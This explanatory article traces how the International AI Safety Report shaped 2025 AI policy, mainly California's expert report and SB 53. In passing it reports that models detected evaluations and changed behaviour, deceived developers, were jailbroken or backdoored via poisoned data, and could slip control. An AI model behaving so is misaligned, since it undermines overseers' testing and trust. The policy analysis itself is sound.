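# How governments and legislatures used the International AI Safety Report in 2025

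## The report, its updates and what counts as policy use

The International AI Safety Report is a review of scientific research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause, and how developers can limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, appeared on 29 January 2025. Two short updates followed in October and November, and a second full edition in February 2026.

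Governments wanted the report to inform policy. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most capable AI models, the European Union finished a code of practice for the developers of such models, and Britain and the United States published national strategies. To interpret a citation of the report in one of these documents, or the lack of one, it helps to know what the report contains, when each part came out, and what a citation can show.

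### Origins and authorship

The report began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The governments there agreed to support a review of research on "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the review and promised to supply the secretariat, according to the UK government's statement of 2 November, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, later described the commission as her own in a UK government press release. Some accounts credit the commission to 30 nations, which is correct for the mandate, but Britain appointed the chair.

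Ninety-six experts contributed to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), though the UK government's official web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives the total as 100. They include a writing group, mostly from universities and research institutes, and senior advisers with very different views of AI risk, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan. They also include an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, shared the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the text, but according to the official page, neither industry nor government had any influence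 over the content.

The report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures from 1 February 2024, requires every edition to be neutral on policy. Bengio and the other writers also argued that policymakers have to decide for themselves how to balance opportunity against risk, and how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. Neutrality probably helped with recruitment too, since China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the EU all nominated someone despite disagreeing about regulating AI.

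One model for these rules was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, as a UK government press release acknowledged. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, as Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022) describe in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* But Bengio makes the final decision on the AI report's text. The panel only advises him, and a member who still disagrees at the end can ask for a footnote or an appendix. A seat on the panel therefore doesn't commit a country to endorsing the report, and its government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

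Panel members can bring the report to their ministries. They are supposed to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the membership list of 4 July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages. The EU's member was an adviser in the European AI Office, and Singapore's came from the agency that regulates its information and media industries. The US member was a lawyer in the Department of Commerce, although the United States later declined to back the 2026 edition. Some officials in these governments therefore knew the report well, whether or not their colleagues cited it.

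### What the 2025 Report contains

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It distinguishes an AI model (the mathematical engine, such as GPT-4) from an AI system (the product built around a model, such as the ChatGPT app). Because the report makes no recommendations, definitions like these are among the few parts a lawmaker can copy directly.

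Bengio and his colleagues organised the evidence around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what its risks are and what techniques exist to reduce them.

The International AI Safety Report found that AI had progressed rapidly, with developers increasing the computing power used for training roughly fourfold each year. Experts disagreed about whether further progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

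The 2025 Report sorted risks into three categories. Malicious use is deliberate harm done with AI, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions are unintended harms, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society and include job losses, market concentration, energy use and copyright infringement. The last label can mislead readers who compare the Report with EU law, where "systemic risk" means large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An AI-enabled biological attack would therefore be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the Report.

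A second division cuts across the three categories. Some harms are already well established, while for others the evidence is only gradually emerging. Putting the two divisions together gives this picture, with the examples that the writers themselves chose for their key findings:

| Category | Established harms | Emerging risks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks |
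| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, biased outputs | Society losing control over general-purpose AI |
| Systemic risks | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on the labour market |

Most of the disagreement was about the risks in the right-hand column. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. On loss of control, they agreed that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but disagreed about nearly everything else, with views ranging from "implausible" to "likely".

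On the third question, the International AI Safety Report found that techniques for managing risk existed but all had serious limits. Developers tested their models mostly by spot checks, which often miss hazards because test conditions differ from real ones. No training method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Companies also knew far more about their systems than governments or outside researchers did, and competition gave both companies and governments a reason to make risk management a lower priority.

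This led to what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", its best-known contribution to policy debate. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may find society unprepared or mitigation impossible. The dilemma is serious because AI risks can grow suddenly. The report gives the example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It mentions two kinds of rules that might ease the dilemma: rules that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. The report recommends neither, and both sides of a regulatory argument can quote the passage.

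The International AI Safety Report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. After that date but before publication, OpenAI released test results showing that its new model, o3, beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers that AI had become more capable since the text was finished.

### The two updates of 2025

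Bengio said he issued shorter updates between full editions because the field was moving so fast. The First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Developers had previously improved models mainly by training larger ones. Since January 2025, many of the biggest gains had instead come from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and from extra computing power during use, which lets a model write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

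In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task that AI could complete half the time rose in a year from 18 minutes of human work to over two hours. AI performed much worse in realistic office settings, and in a simulated software firm the best agents finished 30% of 175 tasks.

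The most useful passage for policymakers concerns safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added mitigations to a model that showed early warning signs. All three companies faced the evidence dilemma in practice and chose to act early. The underlying evidence was still in dispute. In one study, language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols, but many studies in the area lacked peer review or replication.

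Bengio and colleagues were more tentative about other risks. AI was helping both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and it was unclear which side benefited more. Many workers were using AI, but total employment and wages had barely changed. In a small number of laboratory studies, models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

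The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. Because any single safeguard can fail, developers were combining several by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and monitoring their use after release. Attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time, and as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could introduce a hidden flaw. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by less than a year, and fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo the techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from them.

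The second half of that update covers institutions. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks describing how they would test and control their most advanced models, more than double the number at the start of the year. Many of the measures in them were voluntary. The Second Key Update also described new government frameworks, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Here the update drew on policy documents rather than the reverse, and the Code predates any similar passages in the update.

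### Which edition each document could cite

Dates settle some questions before any reading begins. The table lists the report's editions in bold alongside the policy documents.

| Date | Edition or policy document | Newest edition available to the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | **Interim Report** | |
| 13 January 2025 | United Kingdom: AI Opportunities Action Plan | Interim Report |
| 29 January 2025 | **2025 Report** | |
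| 17 June 2025 | California: expert report on frontier AI policy (draft in March) | 2025 Report |
| 10 July 2025 | European Union: Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 Report |
| 23 July 2025 | United States: AI Action Plan | 2025 Report |
| 29 September 2025 | California: governor signs SB 53 | 2025 Report |
| 15 October 2025 | **First Key Update** | |
| 25 November 2025 | **Second Key Update** | |
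| December 2025 | New York: governor signs the RAISE Act (legislature passed it in June) | 2025 Report in June; both updates by December |
| Various dates in 2025 | Parliamentary and congressional hearings | Depends on the date of the hearing |
| Various dates in 2025 | Government documents in Australia, Canada and Singapore | Depends on the date of the document |
| 3 February 2026 | **Second full edition** | |

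The First Key Update came out after the California expert report and the EU Code, and about two weeks after SB 53 was signed, so it cannot have caused any resemblance between those texts and its findings on reasoning models or precautionary safeguards. The British plan preceded the 2025 Report by 16 days and could not have cited it. The plan could have cited the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, which Bengio had presented eight months earlier.

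These dates overstate how late drafters could have added a reference to an update, because most texts are settled some time before publication. New York's law is the clearest case. The legislature voted on it in June, so a reference to either update could have been added only in the changes the governor negotiated afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It came out on 3 February 2026, according to the announcement carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so policy documents from 2025 could not draw on it.

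### Citation, reliance and resemblance

Citations of the report are hard to find because its name has changed repeatedly. In November 2023 it was called the "State of the Science" Report. *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety* shows that by February 2024 it had become the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The Interim Report was titled International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the January 2025 cover carries both that title and the new one, International AI Safety Report. Drafters use both. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), for example, has the new name in its heading and the old one in its first sentence. Searching for only one title will therefore miss some citations, and adding Bengio's name helps catch informal ones.

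A **named citation** is any passage that identifies the report by one of its titles. A committee paper that lists the report in its bibliography but doesn't mention it elsewhere contains only a named citation.

**Substantive reliance** is a stricter standard: a definition, finding or recommendation in the document must rest on the citation. A government paper would meet it if it defined general-purpose AI in the report's words and cited the report as its source, because the definition would lose its authority without the citation.

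**Parallel content** resembles the report's but does not mention the report. For example, a regulator might publish guidance that asks developers for a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will behave within acceptable bounds. The Second Key Update discusses safety cases, but so do several AI companies and engineers in aviation and nuclear power, where the method originated. The regulator could have taken the idea from any of them.

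Similarity between a policy document and this report is especially weak evidence that the drafters used the report. Its founding statement committed it to summarizing existing research without adding new material, so almost every finding has an earlier source that a drafter might have read instead. The phrase "evidence dilemma" is a partial exception because the wording is distinctive, even if the problem is old.

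These three categories describe the text of documents, not the thinking of their drafters. The usual vocabulary for that thinking owes most to Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social research. Weiss set out seven meanings of research use in a 1979 article, which the Social Science Research Council's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Three kinds of use have become standard, and the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) credits their descriptions jointly to Weiss, Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies.

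- *Instrumental use* applies research directly to a decision. A regulator learns how cheaply a user can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and changes a testing rule because of it.
- *Conceptual use* changes how people think about a problem. Officials start to discuss AI regulation as a choice between acting early and waiting too long, as California's expert group did when it took up the evidence dilemma.
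- *Symbolic use*, also called tactical or political, employs research to justify a position. A minister whose bill is already complete quotes the report in its defence.

Weiss thought the second kind was more common than people assume. In a 1977 essay, Weiss wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". If that holds for AI policy, much of the report's effect will produce few citations. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that researchers disagree about what "use" means, and that many have concluded that different purposes need different definitions.

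A table of citations cannot separate these kinds of use. A minister's symbolic quotation may look identical in print to a regulator's instrumental one. Even when reliance on the report looks substantive, the drafters may have chosen their definition before looking for a respectable source to cite. Showing influence would take some sign that the text would have been different without the report, such as an earlier draft, a change after January 2025 or testimony from a drafter.

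A missing citation also doesn't show that research had no influence. Policymakers sometimes use research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum unaware of the studies behind it. Research can also pass through other documents before it reaches a law. Bornmann and colleagues propose a chain for climate policy that runs from scientific assessment reports through policy briefs and government reports to legislation. Statutes seldom have footnotes, and a law at the end of such a chain may owe something to an assessment that its text never mentions.

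### How often policy documents cite research

The usual base rate for policy citations is 0.32% of scientific papers. It comes from *How many scientific papers are mentioned in policy-related documents?* (Haunschild and Bornmann, 2017), which matched 11,254,636 papers from 2000 to 2014 against the policy sources that the company Altmetric tracked and found that 35,504 had at least one mention.

Later figures are higher, largely because the databases have grown. A 2020 analysis by Fang and others put the share at about 1.12%, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Bornmann and colleagues used Overton, a newer index of policy documents, and found a share of 4.98% among the papers they could match. Haunschild and Bornmann warned against using such counts to measure impact until the coverage improved, and the fifteenfold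 spread between estimates supports that warning.

These percentages are not a fair benchmark for the International AI Safety Report. Because the report is a synthesis that governments requested, a handful of citations would put it far ahead of the average journal article without showing much policy use. Review papers are already more likely than ordinary papers to be cited in policy documents, as Bornmann, Haunschild and Werner Marx found for climate research in *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (2015).

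Most policy documents contain no detectable references to scholarly work or to other policy documents. Murat and colleagues examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, and software detected references to scholarly work in 7.7% of them and to other policy documents in 10.6%. One reason, according to Haunschild and Bornmann, is that the people who write policy documents are often not researchers and do not follow scholarly habits of citation.

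Policy citations also accumulate slowly. In the 2017 study, 0.48% of papers from 2005 had a policy mention, the highest share for any year, compared with 0.09% of papers from 2014, the most recent year. A count that stops at the end of 2025 covers only the 2025 Report's first eleven months.

The averages hide wide variation. Overton's 17.5 million documents cover every subject and many kinds of publishers, and the top 1% contain 32 or more scholarly references each. An expert report on AI with hundreds of footnotes belongs near that end of the range, and if it left out the International AI Safety Report, that would need explaining. A short government strategy with few references could omit it for no particular reason.

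## California's expert report and SB 53

California's politicians were arguing about evidence of AI risk before the 2025 Report existed. In 2024 the state legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

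Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

In the same month Newsom asked three experts for a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Wiener's press release on SB 53, he wanted an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models". The wording in the veto message is almost the same. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

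The demand for evidence came from Newsom, four months before the 2025 Report appeared. The Report could offer the working group an existing survey of the evidence and a term, "evidence dilemma", for the problem of not having enough of it.

### What the experts took from the 2025 Report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took most of its basic account of AI capabilities and risks from the 2025 Report. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, and his co-writers Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were also authors of the 2025 Report. Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report, which thanks him for early feedback but doesn't describe it, so readers can't tell from the published text what he changed. He and Bommasani also both helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The California report's praise for the 2025 Report as a "high-quality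 international effort" therefore came partly from people who had worked on it.

The California report first uses the 2025 Report in section 1.1, where it borrows the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that would match or outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. It adds that experts disagree about whether anyone can build AGI, and when. The definition matters little to the California report, since AGI appears in none of the eight key principles at the front.

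Section 1.3 matters much more than the AGI definition. There the California report says that it "build[s] directly upon" the 2025 Report to assess the current state of AI, and it commends the 2025 Report for recording where experts disagree. It uses the older title, shortened to "International Scientific Report on AI", so a search for only "International AI Safety Report" would find the AGI definition but miss this section.

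They then quote the whole passage on the evidence dilemma. This quotation introduces the case for nearly everything they go on to recommend.

The California report's account of AI capabilities closely follows the 2025 Report. Most experts agreed that AI could help with small and medium-sized programming tasks, produce realistic images and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science up to graduate level. It could not do useful housework as a robot, carry out programming projects lasting several days, or reliably avoid false statements. The California report added a newer result, a gold-medal score by OpenAI's o3 model on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. It also repeated the 2025 Report's points that exam scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in real use, that experts disagree about the speed of future progress,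 and that recent gains came largely from scale. Computing power had been growing quickly, as had training datasets, which grew about two and a half times a year.

The California report kept the 2025 Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and its division between established harms and those with "unclear but growing evidence". It replaced "general-purpose AI" with its preferred term, "foundation models". The 2025 Report said that some experts expected society-wide harm within a few years, but the California report changed this to "within the next few months" without giving a reason. The change may be a slip or an attempt to update the estimate, but someone who read only the California report would think the international experts had been more alarmed than they were.

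California's expert report relied substantively on the 2025 Report, both for its survey of capabilities and risks and for the way it set up the policy problem.

### From a shortage of evidence to disclosure rules

The 2025 Report recommends nothing, so the Californians had to get from the dilemma to a policy by themselves. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI is advancing quickly, and experts disagree about how soon the gravest harms could arrive.
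2. Lawmakers who act now may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while those who wait may act too late.
3. Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies, which publish only part of it.
4. A government can bring more of that evidence into the open without first deciding how dangerous AI is.
5. It should therefore make developers disclose more, help outsiders to test models, and collect reports of harm after release.
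6. Lawmakers can use what they learn to decide whether AI needs stricter rules.

The first two steps come from the 2025 Report. The rest is the California report's own, although the 2025 Report also noted that companies know much more than outsiders. The California report cites two other publications for the idea of policy that generates evidence.

They supported the third step with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once people were using them. They also cited the tobacco and oil industries, where the people with the best evidence of harm had a financial reason to keep quiet about it. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty.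 ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Each of the proposed instruments collects a different kind of evidence. *Transparency rules* require developers to disclose what they already know about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release tests and effects on society. *Third-party assessment* finds problems that developers miss or would prefer not to look for. The report notes that many companies' terms of service forbid independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who test models in good faith. *Adverse event reporting* covers what happens after release. The report recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a short list of harms so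 that trivial cases would not overwhelm officials. Aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity already have similar reporting systems.

The argument is attractive because disclosure is fairly cheap and is useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. But it only partly resolves the dilemma. If capabilities leap suddenly, as the quoted passage warns they might, a law that mainly collects information may produce evidence only after the damage is done. The first incident report could be of a catastrophe. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy partly acknowledges this problem, saying that transparency is often insufficient for accountability and needs some means of verification.

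California's expert report also advises policymakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI model adds to the risk from older technologies such as search engines. The marginal risk is small if a chatbot names a dangerous virus that a search engine would also name, but it may be large if the chatbot also helps the user fix a failed laboratory procedure. The advice is the California experts' own, and they cite other work in support, including a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency.

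Marginal risk is a sensible test but hard to apply. The authors themselves note that there are no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human capabilities, which a regulator would need to know. Anyone who has to prove a large marginal risk before acting may therefore face the evidence dilemma again.

### Newer evidence from the developers

The final California report came out six months after the 2025 Report's cut-off date. In section 1.4, which covers changes since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2025 Report for only one development, the improvement in models that reason step by step before they answer. Their evidence of growing danger comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

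In February 2025 OpenAI reported a "medium" level of risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger safeguards it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build weapons of mass destruction. In May it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

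The California report also cited some evidence from outside the companies' model documents, including o3's strong results against expert virologists and research on models that deceive their developers or recognise when they are being tested. But most of its new material on weapons came from companies' reports on themselves. A company may exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one, or play it down to avoid regulation, and outsiders could not easily check for either. The section supports the report's own proposals, because it shows that voluntary disclosure had already given policymakers important information that nobody had verified.

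Much of this material was new to the final version. The system cards from April and May postdate the March draft, and the authors confirm that they added several paragraphs of recent evidence on risk. Their list of changes includes no revisions to the passages on the 2025 Report, so the draft probably treated that report in much the same way. They also added discussion of safety cases, whistleblower protections for people who are not employees, and the constitutional problem of forcing companies to speak, and sharpened their criticism of rules based on computing power alone.

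The draft received more than 60 responses, which section 6 summarises without naming anyone. None of the criticisms in the summary concerns the 2025 Report, but several concern evidence.

Some readers were confused about what evidence-based policy could mean while companies held so much of the information. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on controlled trials or observed harm. It also counts historical comparison, simulation and theoretical prediction as evidence, and argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape human control.

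Other readers thought the historical cases were unfair. They argued that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, because they publish system cards, invite outsiders to attack their models and release safety frameworks. The revised report kept the cases but denied attributing the same motives to AI companies. It also expanded its discussion of how regulation can reward good conduct as well as punish bad conduct.

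Readers also thought the draft had missed recent developments, which the new paragraphs addressed, and asked for a clearer explanation of "marginal risk". Some warned that third-party testing lacked agreed standards. The authors had little basis for disputing this, since they had themselves called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". They generally recorded the criticisms as useful alternative views rather than rebutting each one.

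### How the California report changed SB 53

SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, began as a much smaller bill. In April it proposed protections for employees who warned of severe risks and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains both proposals without mentioning either report, although the 2025 Report had been out for ten weeks and the Californian draft for three. The state Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May.

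Wiener rewrote the bill three weeks after the final California report came out. The 8 July version required large developers to publish safety plans and reports on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. Wiener told a committee that he and his colleagues "incorporated aspects of that working report into SB 53", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters.

There is a strong case that the California report influenced SB 53, based on testimony from the bill's author and changes to the bill's text in the direction the report recommended. Its contribution is less certain. Safety plans, whistleblower protection and CalCompute had all been in SB 1047, so Wiener didn't need experts to suggest them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for him to try again, which seems right.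 The governor had vetoed the first bill for lack of evidence, and he now had a report supporting disclosure that he had requested himself.

No similar case exists for direct influence by the 2025 Report. It had been public since January, and SB 53 stayed narrow all spring.

### Where the 2025 Report appears

Only one committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, named the 2025 Report in its work on SB 53. It did so in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, and in its revised *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for 11 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the staff analyses for the final floor votes, discussed only the California report. The Legislature also discussed only that report in the statute's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53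 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI. This was a stronger description than the experts had used, since they had declined to argue for or against any particular legislation. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described SB 53 as "responsive to the recommendations" and published a statement in which the report's three leaders said, more cautiously, that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

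In July the committee's staff used the evidence dilemma to answer critics who thought the evidence too thin for regulation. They quoted both sides of the dilemma but presented the passage as a warning from Bengio, which made balanced text sound like an argument for the bill. They also applied the term retroactively to Newsom's objection, writing that he had stressed "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma" in his veto. The phrase does not appear in the veto passages they quoted, which he wrote four months before the 2025 Report came out.

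The September analysis draws much more on the 2025 Report and gives page numbers. Staff took from it the definitions of AGI and AI agents, the three risk categories, and a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing power for training as models in 2023. The page numbers, and details that the California report lacks, suggest that someone consulted the 2025 Report directly. But the wording of the risk categories comes from the California report's summary. The analysis uses "malicious risks" and "foundation models" instead of the 2025 Report's "malicious use" and "general-purpose AI", and lists the same seven systemic risks in the same order as the California report. Staff also treated "frontier models" and "general purpose AI" as synonyms, although frontier models are only the most capable general-purpose ones.

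The committee relied substantively on the AGI and agent definitions, but neither entered the bill. Staff used them to explain why the subject mattered, and the bill's provisions already had other sources by then.

Part of the 2025 Report's assessment also reached the statute itself, though less visibly. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues summarised the 2025 Report's list of risks with growing but unclear evidence: large effects on the labour market, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener quoted the last part of that list in his statement on the bill and credited it to the California report. The bill's co-sponsors did the same, adding that SB 53 would "gather more evidence" about these risks. Neither Wiener nor the co-sponsors mentioned that the assessment came from the 2025 Report. In finding (j) of the statute, the Legislature then warned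 of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

Finding (j) is parallel content because the Legislature cited no source for it, but the steps connecting it to the 2025 Report are unusually easy to see. Its wording very probably comes from the 2025 Report by way of the California report. The underlying concerns probably do not, since the April version of SB 53 already covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade control, and its definition of "critical risk" did not depend on either report.

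SB 53 also covers fewer risks than the International AI Safety Report. It leaves out labour-market effects, along with the whole category of systemic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gradual harms spread across society do not fit that definition.

The Senate's floor analysis also describes the evidence dilemma, without naming it or citing its source. It presents a debate between people who fear that early regulation will stifle innovation and people who fear that waiting "may leave society unable to respond". The surrounding paragraphs resemble the Assembly committee's July synopsis, so the writer may have taken the description from there without looking at the 2025 Report.

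### What the statute kept and what it dropped

The Assembly passed the final bill 59–7 on 12 September (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law defines "frontier developers" as those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", who also have annual revenue above $500 million.

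| Advice in the California report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Disclose tests made before release, and how independent the outside testers were | Large frontier developers must publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part |
| Disclose data sources and how people use the models | No such requirement |
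| Encourage third-party assessment and protect researchers who do it | Large frontier developers must describe their use of third parties; no compulsory audits and no safe harbor |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous but lawful conduct | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Frontier developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report |
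| Avoid generic thresholds based on company size, and don't use computing power alone | Thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| Keep thresholds easy to update or replace | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology to the Legislature |

The Legislature copied some of the findings in SB 53 almost word for word from the California report's key principles. The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The corresponding finding in the statute omits third-party evaluations.

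In July the Assembly committee added annual independent audits to SB 53, to start in 2030, saying they would carry out the experts' advice. Amendments of 5 September removed them. Their absence is the law's largest departure from the California report, whose slogan was "trust but verify". California now makes companies disclose more and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no routine independent check on what they publish. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

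Incident reporting looks closer to the experts' advice, at least on paper. They had wanted a narrow list of reportable events, and the September amendments narrowed it further. Developers now have to report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. They must still report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Air-safety investigators learn a great deal from near misses, and a system meant to build up evidence before a disaster could have used more reports of them. Companies' assessments of risks from models they use internally also became less public, since developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

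SB 53 kept the idea of marginal risk. The Assembly committee quoted the experts' advice on it when explaining the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Staff wrote that a search engine might lead someone to the names of deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making one. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given it too.

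The thresholds caused the sharpest argument over what the experts had advised. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the California report against the bill's use of revenue. The report had cautioned against generic measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The associations had a point, and the Legislature conceded part of it in a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. But the report also said that an exemption based on revenue might suit a law meant to protect start-ups, and protecting them was one of SB 53's aims. By combining revenue with computing power, the bill at least avoided relying on computing power alone, which the report had also advised against.

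The associations were less persuasive on confidential reports to the state. They quoted the experts' call for care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities as an argument against SB 53's summaries of internal risks. But the same passage supports publishing general information about risks, and a few lines later the experts wrote that companies could share sensitive commercial information with a government that kept it secure. Anthropic, which supported the bill, also cited the experts, for the principle of "trust but verify". By September both sides were using the California report as an authority, a role the 2025 Report never had in Sacramento.

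Lastly, the experts advised making the thresholds easy to change, because training methods improve and computing power may stop being a good sign of danger. The July version of the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, taking account of the scientific literature and international standards, but the Legislature will have to pass a new law to adopt its recommendations.

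## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Bengio chaired the 2025 Report while helping to lead the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The Code has a long chapter on safety and security that covers several of the report's main risks. The final version of the chapter does not mention the report under any of its titles, but an earlier draft listed the Interim Report of May 2024 as one of four examples.

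### The Code's place in EU law

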